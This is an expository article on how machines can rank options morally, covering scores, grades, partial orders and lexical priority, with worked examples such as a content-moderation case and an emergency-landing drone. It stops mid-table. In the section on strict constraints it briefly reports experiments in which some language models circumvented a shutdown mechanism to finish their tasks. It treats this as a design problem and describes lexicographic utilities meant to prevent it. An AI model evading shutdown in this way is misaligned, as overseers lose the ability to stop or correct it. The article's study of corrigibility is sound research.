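# Ranking options by moral desirability: scores, categories and partial orders in machine decisions

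## The task: comparing options morally before deciding

Ranking options by moral desirability means ordering the actions open to an agent by how morally good or bad they are. When the agent is a machine, this is a topic in machine ethics, which studies how machines should behave towards people, and in value alignment, which aims to make artificial agents act in line with human values. A system that moderates a website or allots hospital beds often has several possible actions, each with moral points for and against it. To choose between them on moral grounds, the system must first evaluate each one in a way that allows comparison. The evaluation may be a number, a grade, a plus or minus sign, or a list of the values that the action serves. These do not all allow the same comparisons, and some leave certain pairs of actions unordered.

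In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) give the example of a software agent moderating social media, which must decide whether to censor a post (O1) or leave it online (O2). The post contains the Vietnam War photograph known as "Napalm Girl" and is meant to inform the public. The photograph shows a naked child, Phan Thi Kim Phúc, who is still alive and is a private individual. It is also a historically significant record of the horrors of war and is in the public domain.

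Several norms bear on the choice: platforms should censor content that resembles child pornography, preserve historically significant material, and leave content alone unless there are compelling moral reasons to intervene. There are important moral reasons against either option. Censoring the post protects children and spares young users a traumatic image, but it also hides a piece of history. Leaving the post up keeps the historical record open, but it somewhat compromises the dignity of the woman in the picture, who may not have consented, and distresses some viewers.

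### Evaluation, assessment, decision

Baum and Slavkovik divide the agent's reasoning into three stages. In the first, moral evaluation, the agent identifies the morally relevant factors, which are the features that count morally for or against an option in the context at hand. It then evaluates each option in light of these factors and gives it a qualitative or quantitative evaluative status. The agent can consider consequences, duties, values and reasons, among other things, but the evaluation does not yet determine what it may do.

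That happens in moral assessment, where the agent sorts the options by deontic status: permissible, forbidden, obligatory, or supererogatory (good beyond what duty requires). Baum and Slavkovik assess the moderation case in two ways. In the first, preserving history matters most. Leaving the post up (O2) promotes it and censoring the post (O1) undermines it, so only O2 is permissible. In the second, the evaluation gives 3 "moral points" to O1 and 4 to O2, and the rule permits every option with a positive score. Both options are then permissible, and only the scores give the agent a reason to prefer O2.

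To sort the options, they draw on the "deontic filter" of Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*. Each moral principle orders the options by permissibility in the current state of the world and permits those at the top of its order. Where several principles share the highest rank, an option passes the filter only if all of them permit it. If two top-ranked principles put different options first, no option passes, not even one that both place second. The filter requires each principle to have some ordering of the options, since a principle without one would have no top set to contribute.

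In the last stage, moral decision, the agent selects an option and carries it out. It normally chooses among the permissible options and may also consider efficiency, its own goals or users' morally insignificant preferences, provided these do not override the moral constraints. If no option is permissible, Baum and Slavkovik suggest that the agent could choose the least objectionable one, ask a human, or defer action.

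They require only that the first stage, evaluation, make the options comparable by moral desirability, "at least in the form of a partial ranking". It need not produce a single number for each option, or anything quantitative.

### Why "forbidden" is not enough for a comparison

Deontic labels, such as "permissible" and "wrong", are too coarse to replace a ranking. In *Consequentialism with Wrongness Depending on the Difficulty of Doing Better*, Gustafsson (2016) discusses consequentialism, the family of views on which the rightness of an act depends on its consequences, using three available acts whose consequences are worth 100, 99 and 0. If only the act with the best consequences is right, the acts worth 99 and 0 are both wrong. A system that stored only the labels could not distinguish these two acts, even though one falls short of the best by 1 unit of value and the other by 100. Gustafsson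 finds it reasonable to call the act worth 0 more wrong than the act worth 99.

Other philosophers would resist the phrase "more wrong". Tappolet, in *The normativity of evaluative concepts*, points out that evaluative words have comparative forms, but deontic words such as "forbidden" apparently do not. One novel can be better than another, and one action more courageous than another, but, as Hume noted, people do not describe one action as more forbidden than another. Her explanation is that deontic concepts apply mainly to actions, and an agent either performs an action or does not. Someone deciding what to do has no use for the conclusion that an act is a bit obligatory. One objection is that a person who must either kill or lie ought to lie, which seems to compare two prohibitions. Tappolet replies that one prohibition can have priority over another without either coming in degrees.

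Hurka (2019), in *More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right*, grants that wrongness has no degrees but defines a related property, seriousness, that does. Murder, car theft and breaking a promise to have lunch are all wrong, but murder is the most serious and the broken promise the least. (Some Stoics disagreed, because they held that all who err equally fail to act correctly.) Hurka compares wrongness to being over six feet tall, which a person either is or is not, though someone can be over by one inch or by ten. Similarly, the features that make an act wrong vary in strength. An act is wrong if it passes a threshold on that underlying scale, and its seriousness is how far past the threshold it lies.

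That distance can be measured in different ways, and the choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two acts. Suppose one act violates a duty of strength ten while fulfilling one of strength six, and another violates a duty of strength six while fulfilling one of strength one. The first act is the more serious wrong if seriousness depends only on the strength of the violated duty, but the second is more serious if it depends on the gap between the violated and fulfilled duties, which is four for the first act and five for the second. Hurka prefers the gap for duties to promote good outcomes, where someone who should have saved ten people from drowning and saved six has done better than someone who saved none. For wrongs such as killing one person to give his organs to five others, he leans towards the strength of the violated duty. A machine that has to pick the least bad of several forbidden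 options therefore also needs instructions for measuring how wrong each one is.

Describing moral differences as degrees of wrongness or as degrees of seriousness makes little difference to machine design. Either way, comparing options requires more information than the label "forbidden" provides.

In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) list five differences between good/bad and right/wrong, taken from the philosopher Selim Berker. One is gradability. Another is that an option can be neither good nor bad, whereas every action is either right or wrong. A third, that good and bad depend on the available alternatives while right and wrong do not, is harder to accept as it stands. On the consequentialist view in Gustafsson's example, the act worth 99 is wrong only because an act worth 100 is also available.

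Knoks and Slavkovik also separate overall categories, which reflect every relevant feature of a situation, from contributory ones, which count toward the final verdict without settling it. In their example, a person can either keep a promise to meet a friend for dinner or save a drowning child. Keeping the promise is good in one respect even though saving the child is required overall. Most theorists accept "good in a respect", but few accept "right in a respect". So evaluation can proceed factor by factor, while assessment, on the usual view, cannot.

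### The moderation case as a table

Baum and Slavkovik put the moderation case into this factor-by-factor form, this time in the context of a news article about the dangers of chemical weapons. They list six factors: the hour of posting (f1), the name of the author (f2), a photo of a naked child (f3), a photo of a living person (f4), a photo in the public domain (f5) and a historically relevant document (f6). They mark three of these, using a plus for morally favourable and a minus for morally unfavourable.

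| Option | f3: photo of a naked child | f5: public domain | f6: historical document |
|---|---|---|---|
| O1: censor the post | + | neutral | − |
| O2: leave the post up | − | + | + |

The photograph has all three features whichever option the agent chooses, so each plus or minus records how an option bears on a feature. Censoring gets a plus on f3 because it fits the norm of protecting children, and a minus on f6 because it suppresses a historical document. Leaving the post up gets a minus on f3 because of concerns about dignity and exposure.

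The table unsurprisingly omits the hour of posting and the author's name. It also omits f4, the fact that the photographed woman is alive, which is more surprising because Baum and Slavkovik's informal description counts this fact among the morally salient considerations. The table therefore already reflects a judgement about what matters, and under a different judgement, it would have another column.

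### The vocabulary of rankings

To turn such marks into an order, we write x ≽ y for "x is at least as good as y". The relation is transitive, so if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z. For two different options x and y, there are four possibilities.

- x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not: x ranks above y.
- y ≽ x holds and x ≽ y does not: y ranks above x.
- Both hold: x and y tie.
- Neither holds: x and y are an unranked pair.

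A complete ranking has no unranked pairs. A partial ranking may have some, and it may also have ties. Here, a pair counts as "unranked" regardless of why the order is missing.

The economist and philosopher Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, gives the example of Ashraf, who is fighting a terrorist group and can prevent only one of two attacks. In outcome x, the group destroys the historic city of Nineveh and kills no one. In outcome y, it kills a thousand people elsewhere, and Nineveh stands. After reasoning as far as he can, Ashraf judges neither outcome to be at least as good as the other. He easily judges both better than z, the destruction of the whole of Iraq. We can add a fourth outcome, w, to show a tie. In w, the group kills a thousand different people, and Ashraf judges this exactly as bad as y.

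```
      x               y  =  w
        \            /
         \          /
          \        /
              z
```

When a line joins two outcomes in the diagram, the higher one ranks above the lower one. The equals sign marks the tie between w and y. A line from y to z also applies to w, because transitivity guarantees that anything ranked above or below y has the same ranking relative to w. Transitivity doesn't guarantee this for unranked pairs. For example, x and y are unranked, but an outcome could rank above y and still be unranked against x.

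An option is best if it is at least as good as every other available option. It is undominated if no available option ranks above it. In the diagram, x, y and w are all undominated, but none is best because x is unranked against the other two. If x were not available, y and w would both be best. Sen uses the mathematical terms "optimal" for best and "maximal" for undominated. Every best option is undominated, and in a complete ranking every undominated option is also best. A transitive ranking of a finite list of options always has at least one undominated option, but it may have no best one.

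Sen argues in much of his lecture that a reasoned choice does not require a best option. Ashraf has sufficient reason to choose x or y over z, even though x and y are not ranked against each other. Sen says logic does not require y to be at least as good as x whenever x is not better than y, so a critic who insists on this must give a reason. Pointing out that a complete ranking would make decisions easier begs the question. The burden of proof therefore falls on designers who assume completeness from the start, although the argument does not show that incomplete rankings are common.

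The term "partial order" can cause confusion because its strict mathematical sense is too narrow for moral evaluation. In that sense, a partial order is reflexive (every option is at least as good as itself), transitive and antisymmetric. Antisymmetry means that if x ≽ y and y ≽ x, then x and y are the same option. Such an order cannot represent ties between distinct options, so it could not show y and w in the diagram as equally bad. Baum and Slavkovik use the antisymmetric definition to model the preferences of people whose views a machine might combine, but one of their own rules for the moderation case can produce a tie between two different actions. The rule gives each option the mark of its most decisive factor, so if that factor is f6 for O1 and f3 for O2, both options receive a minus. A partial ranking can express this tie because it drops antisymmetry. A "better than" relation alone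 would not be enough either, because it cannot distinguish a tie from an unranked pair, since neither option is better in either case.

The table does not rank O1 and O2 without a rule for combining its marks. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every factor and better on at least one. O2 does better than O1 on f5 and f6 but worse on f3, so neither dominates, and an agent that compared them only factor by factor would leave them unranked. Taken literally, the requirement of "at least" a partial ranking would still be met, because even a ranking that leaves every pair unranked meets it. But O1 and O2 are the only pair here, so leaving them unranked gives the moderation agent no guidance on which to choose. The requirement constrains the evaluation only if we also specify which pairs the evaluation ought to order.

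### Two gaps in the formal model

Baum and Slavkovik's formal definitions do not quite match their description of the stages. In the definitions, moral evaluation is a function

f_M : A × C → 2^F

where A is the set of options, C the set of possible contexts and 2^F the collection of all subsets of the factor set F. The function takes an option and a context and returns the morally relevant factors. It returns no evaluative status, although the informal description makes assigning one the final step of evaluation. Scores enter only in a special case of the model for situations described in terms of values, through a valuation function v_M, and v_M is a component of moral assessment. The ranking comes later still. Baum and Slavkovik define it, as an optional addition, over the set of permissible options.

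The ranking that evaluation was supposed to supply first appears inside assessment, and it excludes forbidden options. This matters most when every option is forbidden. If any minus is enough to veto an option, O1 and O2 both fail, so the set of permissible options is empty and so is the ranking over it. Yet one of the suggested fallbacks is to select the least morally objectionable option, which requires comparing the forbidden options that the ranking leaves out. The repair is simple, since v_M already assigns a score to every option. Moving v_M into the evaluation stage and defining the ranking over all of A would bring the formal model into line with the informal one, and the filter for permissibility could then come after the ranking.

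The other gap is in the table. In the formal example, f3, f5 and f6 are relevant to O2, but only f3 is relevant to O1. Baum and Slavkovik nevertheless rate O1 on f6, where it gets its minus. If f6 is not relevant to censoring, O1 should have no mark there.

The inconsistency can change the ranking. Under the rule that uses only the most decisive factor, O1 (censoring the post) and O2 (leaving it up) tie, because f6 gives O1 a minus. Without f6, O1 has only the plus from f3, so it ranks above O2. The inconsistency also affects a net count of pluses and minuses. On the full table O1 scores 0 and O2 scores 1, but without f6 in its row O1 also scores 1 and the two options tie. A count of pluses alone gives O1 one and O2 two in either case.

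The trouble may come from an ambiguity in the definition of evaluation, which refers to the factors relevant in a decision situation "or, more precisely", to some option in it. The broader reading, in which factors are relevant to the situation as a whole, works better for comparing options. A picture's status as a historical document counts in favour of leaving it up and, for the same reason, against taking it down, so a system that considers this fact for only one option is not comparing the two on the same terms. On the broader reading, both options receive a mark in all three columns, and the table Baum and Slavkovik print needs no correction.

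## Qualitative evaluations: signs, grades and priority levels

Marks such as "+" or "wrong" can rank options only if there is a rule for comparing the marks. In the introductory lecture *Machine ethics*, Slavkovik asks which of several hard things a machine should do. The accompanying slide shows options with the numbers 7, 3 and 0, along with descriptions such as "harmful to 1", "harms privacy" and "increases safety". Anyone can order the numbers, but to order the descriptions, a designer must first decide how harm to one person compares with a loss of privacy.

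### Signs and grades

The simplest mark is a sign on a single factor. Plus ranks above neutral and neutral above minus, so in the moderation table f3 (the photo of a naked child) favours censoring the post (O1), while f5 (public domain) and f6 (historical document) favour leaving it up (O2). A sign gives the direction of a moral consideration but not its size. O1 would get the same minus on f6 whether censoring hid the photograph from a few users or from everyone.

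A rule that uses only signs can fail badly. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) reports such a failure in a smart-home agent. The house was on fire and it was dark outside, so the agent had to turn on the lights for people to see their way out. In the model, the lights had a value of −1, because they consume resources, and people's safety had a value of 10. The agent followed the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology that forbids, among other things, using a negative consequence as the means to a positive one. Because the lights had a negative value and were a means of escape, the agent ruled out the evacuation.

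The model contained the sizes 1 and 10, but this condition used only their signs. Dennis and Fisher are inclined to fix the causal model, so that resource consumption follows from the lights being on and is no longer a step towards the evacuation. That would rescue the people in this house, but the condition would still use only the signs.

A grade, such as "good", "acceptable" or "bad", applies to an option as a whole. Grades form an ordinal scale, on which only the order has meaning, so they show which of two options is better but not by how much. They also don't show differences between options with the same grade. In Slavkovik's lecture, two options have the values −1 and −30, and both get the label "wrong". The remark "maybe less wrong" appears between them, but the label alone cannot support that comparison.

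The label here is deontic, but evaluative grades lose information in the same way. Suppose a designer calls everything below zero "bad" and everything above it "good". Options worth −1 and 1 then get different grades although they are only 2 points apart, while −1 and −30 share a grade although they are 29 points apart. Adding grades reduces this loss but doesn't remove it. If everything below −10 were graded "very bad", −1 and −30 would get different grades, but −11 and −30 would still share one.

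Two options with the same grade may be equally good, or one may be slightly better, or the person grading them may have had no view about which is better. A shared grade is therefore not enough evidence for a program to record two options as tied.

### Deriving "better" from "good"

Philosophers have mostly defined "good" in terms of "better". Georg Henrik von Wright, in *The Logic of Preference* (1963), counted a state of affairs as good if it is preferable to its absence. Sven Ove Hansson, in *Defining "Good" and "Bad" in Terms of "Better"* (1990), looked for definitions on which anything at least as good as a good thing is also good. Defining "better" in terms of "good" is harder because a single division into good and bad yields only two tiers.

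In the early 1980s the logician Johan van Benthem showed how to derive comparisons from such labels by changing the group under comparison. A man of average height is tall among jockeys but not among basketball players. On this approach, option x is better than option y if, in some set containing both, x counts as good and y does not.

Gustafsson's three acts, worth 100, 99 and 0, show how this works if "good" is reserved for the best act in the set. With all three acts available, only the act worth 100 is good, and the other two share a label. With only the acts worth 99 and 0 available, the act worth 99 is good and the other is not, so 99 ranks above 0. The whole order can be worked out from the labels in both sets, but not how far apart the acts are.

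The method requires that if x is good and y is not good in one set, their labels are never reversed in another. Under some further conditions from van Benthem, it produces a complete ranking with ties. Hansson and Fenrong Liu applied the approach to value terms in *From Good to Better* (2014).

A machine could use the method if people labelled its options in several sets. The moderation case has only O1 and O2, so only one set contains both. A designer could add a third option, such as showing the post behind a warning, but the new labels would help only if people's standards for "good" changed depending on the options in the set.

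### Comparing sets of satisfied values

A list of the values that each option satisfies preserves more information than a single grade. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for robots to rank plans, or sequences of actions, using such lists. Each value, such as "never do anything dangerous", is a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what holds always, eventually or until something else happens. The robot works out what would happen if it carried out a plan and checks which formulas would be true. If no plan satisfies all the values, the robot faces what Grandi and colleagues call a moral conflict.

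When all values have the same priority, plans can be compared by inclusion or by counting. Inclusion ranks one plan above another if the first satisfies every value the second does and at least one more. This is dominance for factors that an option either satisfies or does not. Counting ranks plans by how many values they satisfy.

In the moderation case, we can take a plus to mean that the option satisfies the value behind that factor. O1 then satisfies {f3} and O2 satisfies {f5, f6}. Neither set contains the other, so set inclusion doesn't rank the options. Counting the satisfied values ranks O2 first, because it satisfies two and O1 satisfies one.

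Counting agrees with inclusion whenever inclusion ranks a pair, because a set has more members than any of its proper subsets. For the pairs that only counting ranks, the result depends on treating all the values on a level as equally important and on how the designer divides up the factors. Baum and Slavkovik say that leaving the post up promotes public access through both f5 and f6. If we merged these into a single factor, each option would satisfy one value and counting would produce a tie. Inclusion would leave the pair unranked either way.

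There is no agreed way to make this division. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) surveys several systems and finds that their ethical features vary widely. One system treats "do not collide with people" and "do not collide with aircraft" as separate features, although both concern safety. A healthcare robot's features include "good" and "readiness", which mostly means how charged its battery is.

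Sets also lose a distinction that the signs preserved. The table has three marks, but a set records only whether an option satisfies a value, so neutral and minus become the same. O2 satisfies more values than O1 only because of f5, on which O1 (censoring) is neutral, not negative. If we count only minuses, the options are level at one violation each, since O1 violates f6 and O2 violates f3.

Grandi and colleagues acknowledge that their system is less suited to values that a plan satisfies to some degree. Dignity in the moderation case is probably one of these, since leaving the post up compromises it only somewhat.

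### Lexical priority

Giving every value the same priority can have absurd results. Grandi and colleagues imagine a robot that can satisfy either "do not kill humans" or "do not leave the door open", but not both. Counting makes the two options tie, and inclusion leaves them unranked. Lexical priority solves this by comparing options on higher values first and using lower values only to break ties. Dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match.

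Grandi and colleagues divide the values into levels Ω₁, Ω₂, …, Ωₘ, with Ω₁ the most important. Let Sat(Ωₖ, π) be the set of values on level k that plan π satisfies. In their qualitative ordering, plan π₂ is at least as good as plan π₁ if one of two conditions holds:

- Sat(Ωₖ, π₁) = Sat(Ωₖ, π₂) on every level k.
- On some level k, Sat(Ωₖ, π₁) is strictly contained in Sat(Ωₖ, π₂), and the two plans satisfy exactly the same values on every level above k.

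The quantitative ordering replaces the sets by their sizes. Writing |S| for the number of members of S, plan π₂ is at least as good as π₁ if one of these holds:

- |Sat(Ωₖ, π₁)| = |Sat(Ωₖ, π₂)| on every level k.
- On some level k, |Sat(Ωₖ, π₁)| < |Sat(Ωₖ, π₂)|, and the numbers are equal on every level above k.

The orderings differ in when they move down a level. The qualitative ordering moves down only if the two plans satisfy exactly the same values. If each plan satisfies a value that the other does not, the pair stays unranked, whatever the lower levels contain. The quantitative ordering moves down whenever the numbers match, even if the plans satisfy different values. It therefore yields a complete ranking, but only by treating different values on the same level as interchangeable.

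In Grandi and colleagues' main example, a person is blocking a robot that delivers blood in a hospital. The robot can ask the person to move and wait, which causes a delay, or it can sound an air horn, which is annoying and, near the operating theatre, dangerous. The first-level value is never to do anything dangerous, and the second-level value is never to annoy anyone. The robot also has two goals, to reach its destination and to get there without delay. Grandi and colleagues call the position of these goals in the list of levels the robot's "degree of morality".

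Suppose the robot is far from the theatre and its goals are on the third level. Both plans are safe, and asking is better on the second level because it annoys no one. For an urgent delivery, the goals move up to the second level and annoyance moves down to the third. Using the horn then ranks higher because it achieves both goals, while asking achieves only one. Near the theatre, using the horn fails on the first level, so the robot asks politely even if the delivery is urgent. Grandi and colleagues recommend never placing the goals on the first level.

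In the same example, far from the theatre, each plan satisfies three of the four values and goals. Without levels, inclusion therefore leaves the plans unranked and counting makes them tie. The ranking depends entirely on the levels, which the designer has to supply.

The moderation case is just as sensitive. The table shows which option each method ranks first under four arrangements of the levels.

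| Levels, highest first | Inclusion | Counting satisfied values | Counting violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| f3, f5 and f6 together | unranked | O2 | tie |
| f3, then f5 and f6 | O1 | O1 | O1 |
| f6, then f3 and f5 | O2 | O2 | O2 |
| f3 and f6 together, then f5 | unranked | O2 | tie |

When either f3 or f6 is alone on the first level, all three methods agree, and the result depends only on which of the two values is there. In the last row, O1 satisfies f3 and O2 satisfies f6. Inclusion stops at this point, before reaching f5. Counting satisfied values gives one for each option, so the comparison moves down to f5, which favours O2.

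Baum and Slavkovik call their rule that ties O1 and O2 "priority-based", but it evaluates censoring the post by f6 and leaving it up by f3. Lexical priority uses the same first factor for both options, so it cannot produce this tie. They also mention context-dependent hierarchies, in which freedom of expression outweighs privacy only when there is an overriding public interest. The news article about chemical weapons might be such a case, and f6 would then come first.

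Lexical rankings are easy to explain because whenever one plan beats another, a particular value or set of values decided it. Grandi and colleagues also prove that a computer can compare two given plans in polynomial time. Checking that no better plan exists is much harder (PSPACE-complete, like classical planning). This doesn't matter for a moderation agent with two options, but a robot that can combine many actions may never find out whether a better plan exists.

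### Ethical policies for an unmanned aircraft

The most thoroughly checked use of lexical ideas in machine ethics is the agent described in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), which chooses among plans by ranking them according to the principles they violate. Its "ethical policy" is a finite list of principles with a complete ranking, ties allowed, of how bad it is to violate each one. As Dennis and Fisher explain in their 2018 survey, a separate planning system proposes the plans and annotates each with the principles it affects. The agent then orders the plans using the policy for the current context.

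Dennis and Fisher's 2024 paper describes the test case, an unmanned aircraft that must make an emergency landing. Harming people is the gravest violation, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property. The agent prefers plans that violate the fewest principles "both in number and in gravity". It has up to four places to land, listed here from best to worst.

| Landing site | Principle violated |
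|---|---|
| Empty field | none |
| Field with overhead power lines | do not damage property |
| Empty public road | do not damage property |
| Field with people in it | do not harm people |

The second and third sites tie because both are annotated only as violating the property principle, even though landing near the power lines might also hit objects on the ground, possibly including other aircraft.

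Dennis and Fisher checked the agent's behaviour by model checking, in which a program explores every possible execution of a system and tests whether a given property always holds. They covered every combination of available landing sites and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft lands on the road only if the empty field is unavailable. Testing a few scenarios by hand could miss a combination in which the agent chooses wrongly.

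*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) gives the general result in two parts. The agent never carries out a plan that it knows to be unethical if it has an ethical one. If every plan violates some principle, it chooses the least unethical. The result is limited by what the agent knows, and Dennis and colleagues likewise claim only that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan to the best of its beliefs. If the planner overlooks the people in a field, the aircraft may land on them without violating the verified property.

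The proof also assumes that the ranking of principles is correct. Dennis and Fisher illustrate this with a robot that tries to keep a person away from danger and ranks its possible tasks by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law protects humans, the second requires obedience and the third protects the robot. They model-checked the agent with two or three tasks and every possible pattern of preferences under the laws. Whenever it chose a task that violated the third law, every alternative violated the first or second. This showed that the agent followed Asimov's ordering, but Dennis and Fisher note that they did not check whether the ordering matched the values of the people affected.

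People's approval of the rules would not settle that question either. Dennis and Fisher argue that many people could have approved the smart home's rules without noticing that the rules prevented an evacuation in the dark, so they also recommend testing policies on scenarios where the right choice is clear. The aircraft's four landing sites are such a test, since almost anyone would agree that an empty field is better than one with people in it. The policy's ranking of animals above the aircraft is easier to dispute, and none of the four sites tests it.

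Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, objects that model checking of this kind assumes a single context that the designers have foreseen and only one applicable plan. The second part of the objection seems mistaken, because the aircraft chooses among up to four plans. The first part is stronger, because the check covers every combination of the four landing sites but not a fifth kind of site that raises a concern missing from the policy.

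### Formal Raising

In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) propose using explicit priorities in the development of AI models as well as in the models' decisions. They build on "model raising", a proposal to teach models values from the beginning of training instead of adding them afterwards. They would represent some of these values as properties that a computer can check. So far they have a short C program that compares actions, some worked examples, and an outline of how to use the results in training.

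Each property has a priority, and an action either violates it or does not. The program counts violations separately at each priority:

V_Π(a) = the number of properties with priority Π that action a violates

To compare two actions, the program finds the highest priority at which their violation counts differ and ranks the action with fewer violations at that priority higher. Suppose an attacker asks where someone is. Telling the truth violates protection of life (priority 100), and lying violates truthfulness (priority 50). The counts first differ at 100, so the program ranks the lie higher. This requires no special exception to truthfulness, and the program still records the lie as a violation. Only the order of the priorities matters, so replacing 100 and 50 with 2 and 1 would give the same ranking.

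When the counts match at every priority, the program reports that the case is "underdetermined". A person can then decide, or the designers can add another property. Drechsler and Plump object to settling such cases with an arbitrary tie-breaker, which would give a false impression of certainty. They also suggest using these cases as training material, because they show where the properties fail to distinguish between actions.

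Drechsler and Plump describe underdetermination as a case in which two actions satisfy exactly the same properties, but their program compares only the number of violations. If f3 and f6 have the same priority in the moderation case, O1 and O2 have one violation each and the program reports underdetermination, although one option suppresses a historical document and the other exposes a naked child. The person who receives this report cannot tell whether the options are morally alike or in serious conflict. The problem does not arise with Drechsler and Plump's own list, where every property has a different priority. Comparing the sets of violated properties as well as their sizes would fix it.

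The program also allows "hard" properties, which it checks before the priorities. It rejects an action that violates a hard property whenever some alternative violates none. In the illustrative list, non-discrimination is a hard property but protection of life is not. Drechsler and Plump give the example of a discriminatory action that would avoid a minor inconvenience, and rejecting it seems right. But the same rule would reject a discriminatory action that saves a life in favour of a non-discriminatory one that endangers it, even though protecting life has a priority of 100.

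### Trivial differences and strict constraints

This is an example of the main objection to lexical priority, which is that any difference at a higher level, however small, outweighs any loss below it. The same objection applies to the aircraft's policy. Because the policy treats harming animals as worse than damaging property, it ranks a landing that injures one rabbit below one that cuts off a town's electricity. If f3 comes first in the moderation case, the slightest concern about exposure would justify removing the most important historical photograph.

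In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) defend lexical priority for strict constraints. Their example is the shutdown problem, which is to design an AI agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to cause or prevent the pressing, and otherwise does its job well. They cite experiments in which some large language models circumvented a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks.

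Suppose an agent's utility is the value of its task plus a separate value for the state of its shutdown button. If it prefers one state to the other, it has a reason to bring that state about by causing or preventing the pressing of the button. Benavoli and colleagues therefore make the preference depend on the human's instruction, so that shutting down is better if the human says "shut down" and staying on is better if the human says "don't shut down".

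A finite penalty for disobedience would still not always prevent it. If the penalty for ignoring a shutdown instruction is 1,000 units of utility, an agent will ignore the instruction for a task worth 1,001. Real numbers have the Archimedean property, which means that for any number there is a whole number at least as large, so enough small gains will exceed any fixed penalty. Benavoli and colleagues give up this property and use lexicographic utilities, which assign each option a list of values, here one for obeying the shutdown instruction and one for the task. The second value matters only when options tie on the first, so no task is valuable enough to justify disobedience.

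If no task could be worth more than 1,000 units, a penalty of 1,001 would give the same ranking as an infinite one. Nallur describes a robot that used finite penalties for breaking Asimov's laws, with the largest for the first law. He considers its ethics "extremely fragile" because a typing error in the code could reverse the priorities. With explicit levels, the priorities do not depend on the sizes of the penalties, but a designer can still put the levels in the wrong order.

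The defence is convincing for shutdown because an agent either obeys the instruction or does not, so no option is better than another by a trivial amount of obedience. When no one has given the instruction, the options are usually equal on the first level, and the agent can choose among them by the value of the task.

Lexical priority is harder to justify for values that come in degrees. In the robot based on Asimov's laws, one task is better than another under the first law if it keeps the person further from danger. Two tasks will rarely keep the person at exactly the same distance, so the first law will decide almost every comparison, and a centimetre of extra distance will outweigh any order the person has given. Exposure in the moderation case is also a matter of degree, since it depends on who sees the photograph and how prominently it appears. Giving f3 lexical priority therefore needs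 a better argument than the one for shutdown.

Drechsler and Plump accept that a complete order of priorities may be too rigid and suggest thresholds as one refinement. A designer could say that a task violates the first law only if the person comes within one metre of danger. It would then no longer matter whether the person stayed two or three metres away, but a centimetre's difference at the one-metre mark would still determine whether the task violated the law.

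Ignoring small differences between tasks is riskier, because it can make the ranking circular. Suppose the robot ignores differences in distance of less than half a metre and, in those cases, prefers the task that fulfils more orders. Task A keeps the person 1.8 metres from danger and fulfils one order, task B keeps them at 1.4 metres and fulfils two, and task C keeps them at 1.0 metres and fulfils three. B ranks above A and C ranks above B, because each pair differs by only 0.4 metres and the higher-ranked task fulfils more orders. But A ranks above C, because 0.8 metres is too large a difference to ignore. Each task ranks below another, so the robot has no undominated option.

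## Numerical scores and what the numbers must mean

A numerical score would have prevented the robot's circular ranking. If every task has a number and tasks with higher numbers rank higher, the ranking can't be circular, because a circle would require a number to be larger than itself. A score also lets a centimetre of extra distance count for a little instead of overriding everything else.

A designer who scores options has to say what the numbers mean. Baum and Slavkovik give 3 "moral points" to censoring the post (O1) and 4 to leaving it up (O2). These numbers might mean only that O2 is better. They might also mean that the difference in desirability between O1 and O2 is the same as between options scored 7 and 8, or even that O2 is a third better than O1. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before.

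### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Psychologists faced the same question about sensations. In the 1930s, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years debating whether anyone can measure sensations such as how loud a sound seems. Its members could not agree, mainly because they meant different things by "measurement". In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist Stevens (1946) answered that measuring means assigning numerals to things according to a rule, and that different rules produce different kinds of scale. He told the kinds apart by asking how someone could change all the numbers on a scale and still have it serve its purpose.

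| Scale | Changes that preserve its meaning | Example | What it can express about options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any change that keeps the order | hardness of minerals | x is better than y |
| Interval | x′ = ax + b, with a > 0 | temperature in Celsius | x exceeds y by twice as much as y exceeds z |
| Ratio | x′ = ax, with a > 0 | length | x is twice as good as y |

Stevens also listed a nominal scale, on which numerals are only names, like the numbers on football shirts. It cannot rank anything.

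Gustafsson's three acts, worth 100, 99 and 0, show how the scales differ. Squaring the numbers gives 10,000, 9,801 and 0, which is equally acceptable on an ordinal scale because the order is the same. But the gap between the best two acts grows from 1 to 199, so ordinal scores can't support the claim that the second act only just falls short. An interval scale rules out squaring but allows doubling every number and adding 10, which gives 210, 208 and 10. The gap between the second and third acts is still 99 times the gap between the first and second, but the ratio of the best act's score to the second's has changed from 100/99 to 210/208.

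According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 140 and 86, a ratio of about 1.6. *Measurement and Measurement Theory* says that statements whose truth depends on the choice of scale are of little use in science.

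Baum and Slavkovik's rule that permits every option with a positive score depends on where the scale puts zero. If the moral points form an interval scale, a designer may subtract 3.5 from both scores. The options keep their order and the gap between them stays at 1, but O1 now has −0.5 and O2 has 0.5, so the rule permits only O2. A designer who wants to use this rule must first say what kind of option scores zero, for example one that makes nothing morally better or worse.

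### Adding up grades

Moral evaluations often begin as grades, which programmers often turn into numbers and add. Suppose an evaluator grades each option as poor, fair, good or excellent on two factors. Option A is excellent on the first factor and poor on the second. Option B is good on the first and fair on the second.

| Numbers for poor, fair, good, excellent | Score of A | Score of B | Ranks higher |
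|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 3 + 2 = 5 | tie |
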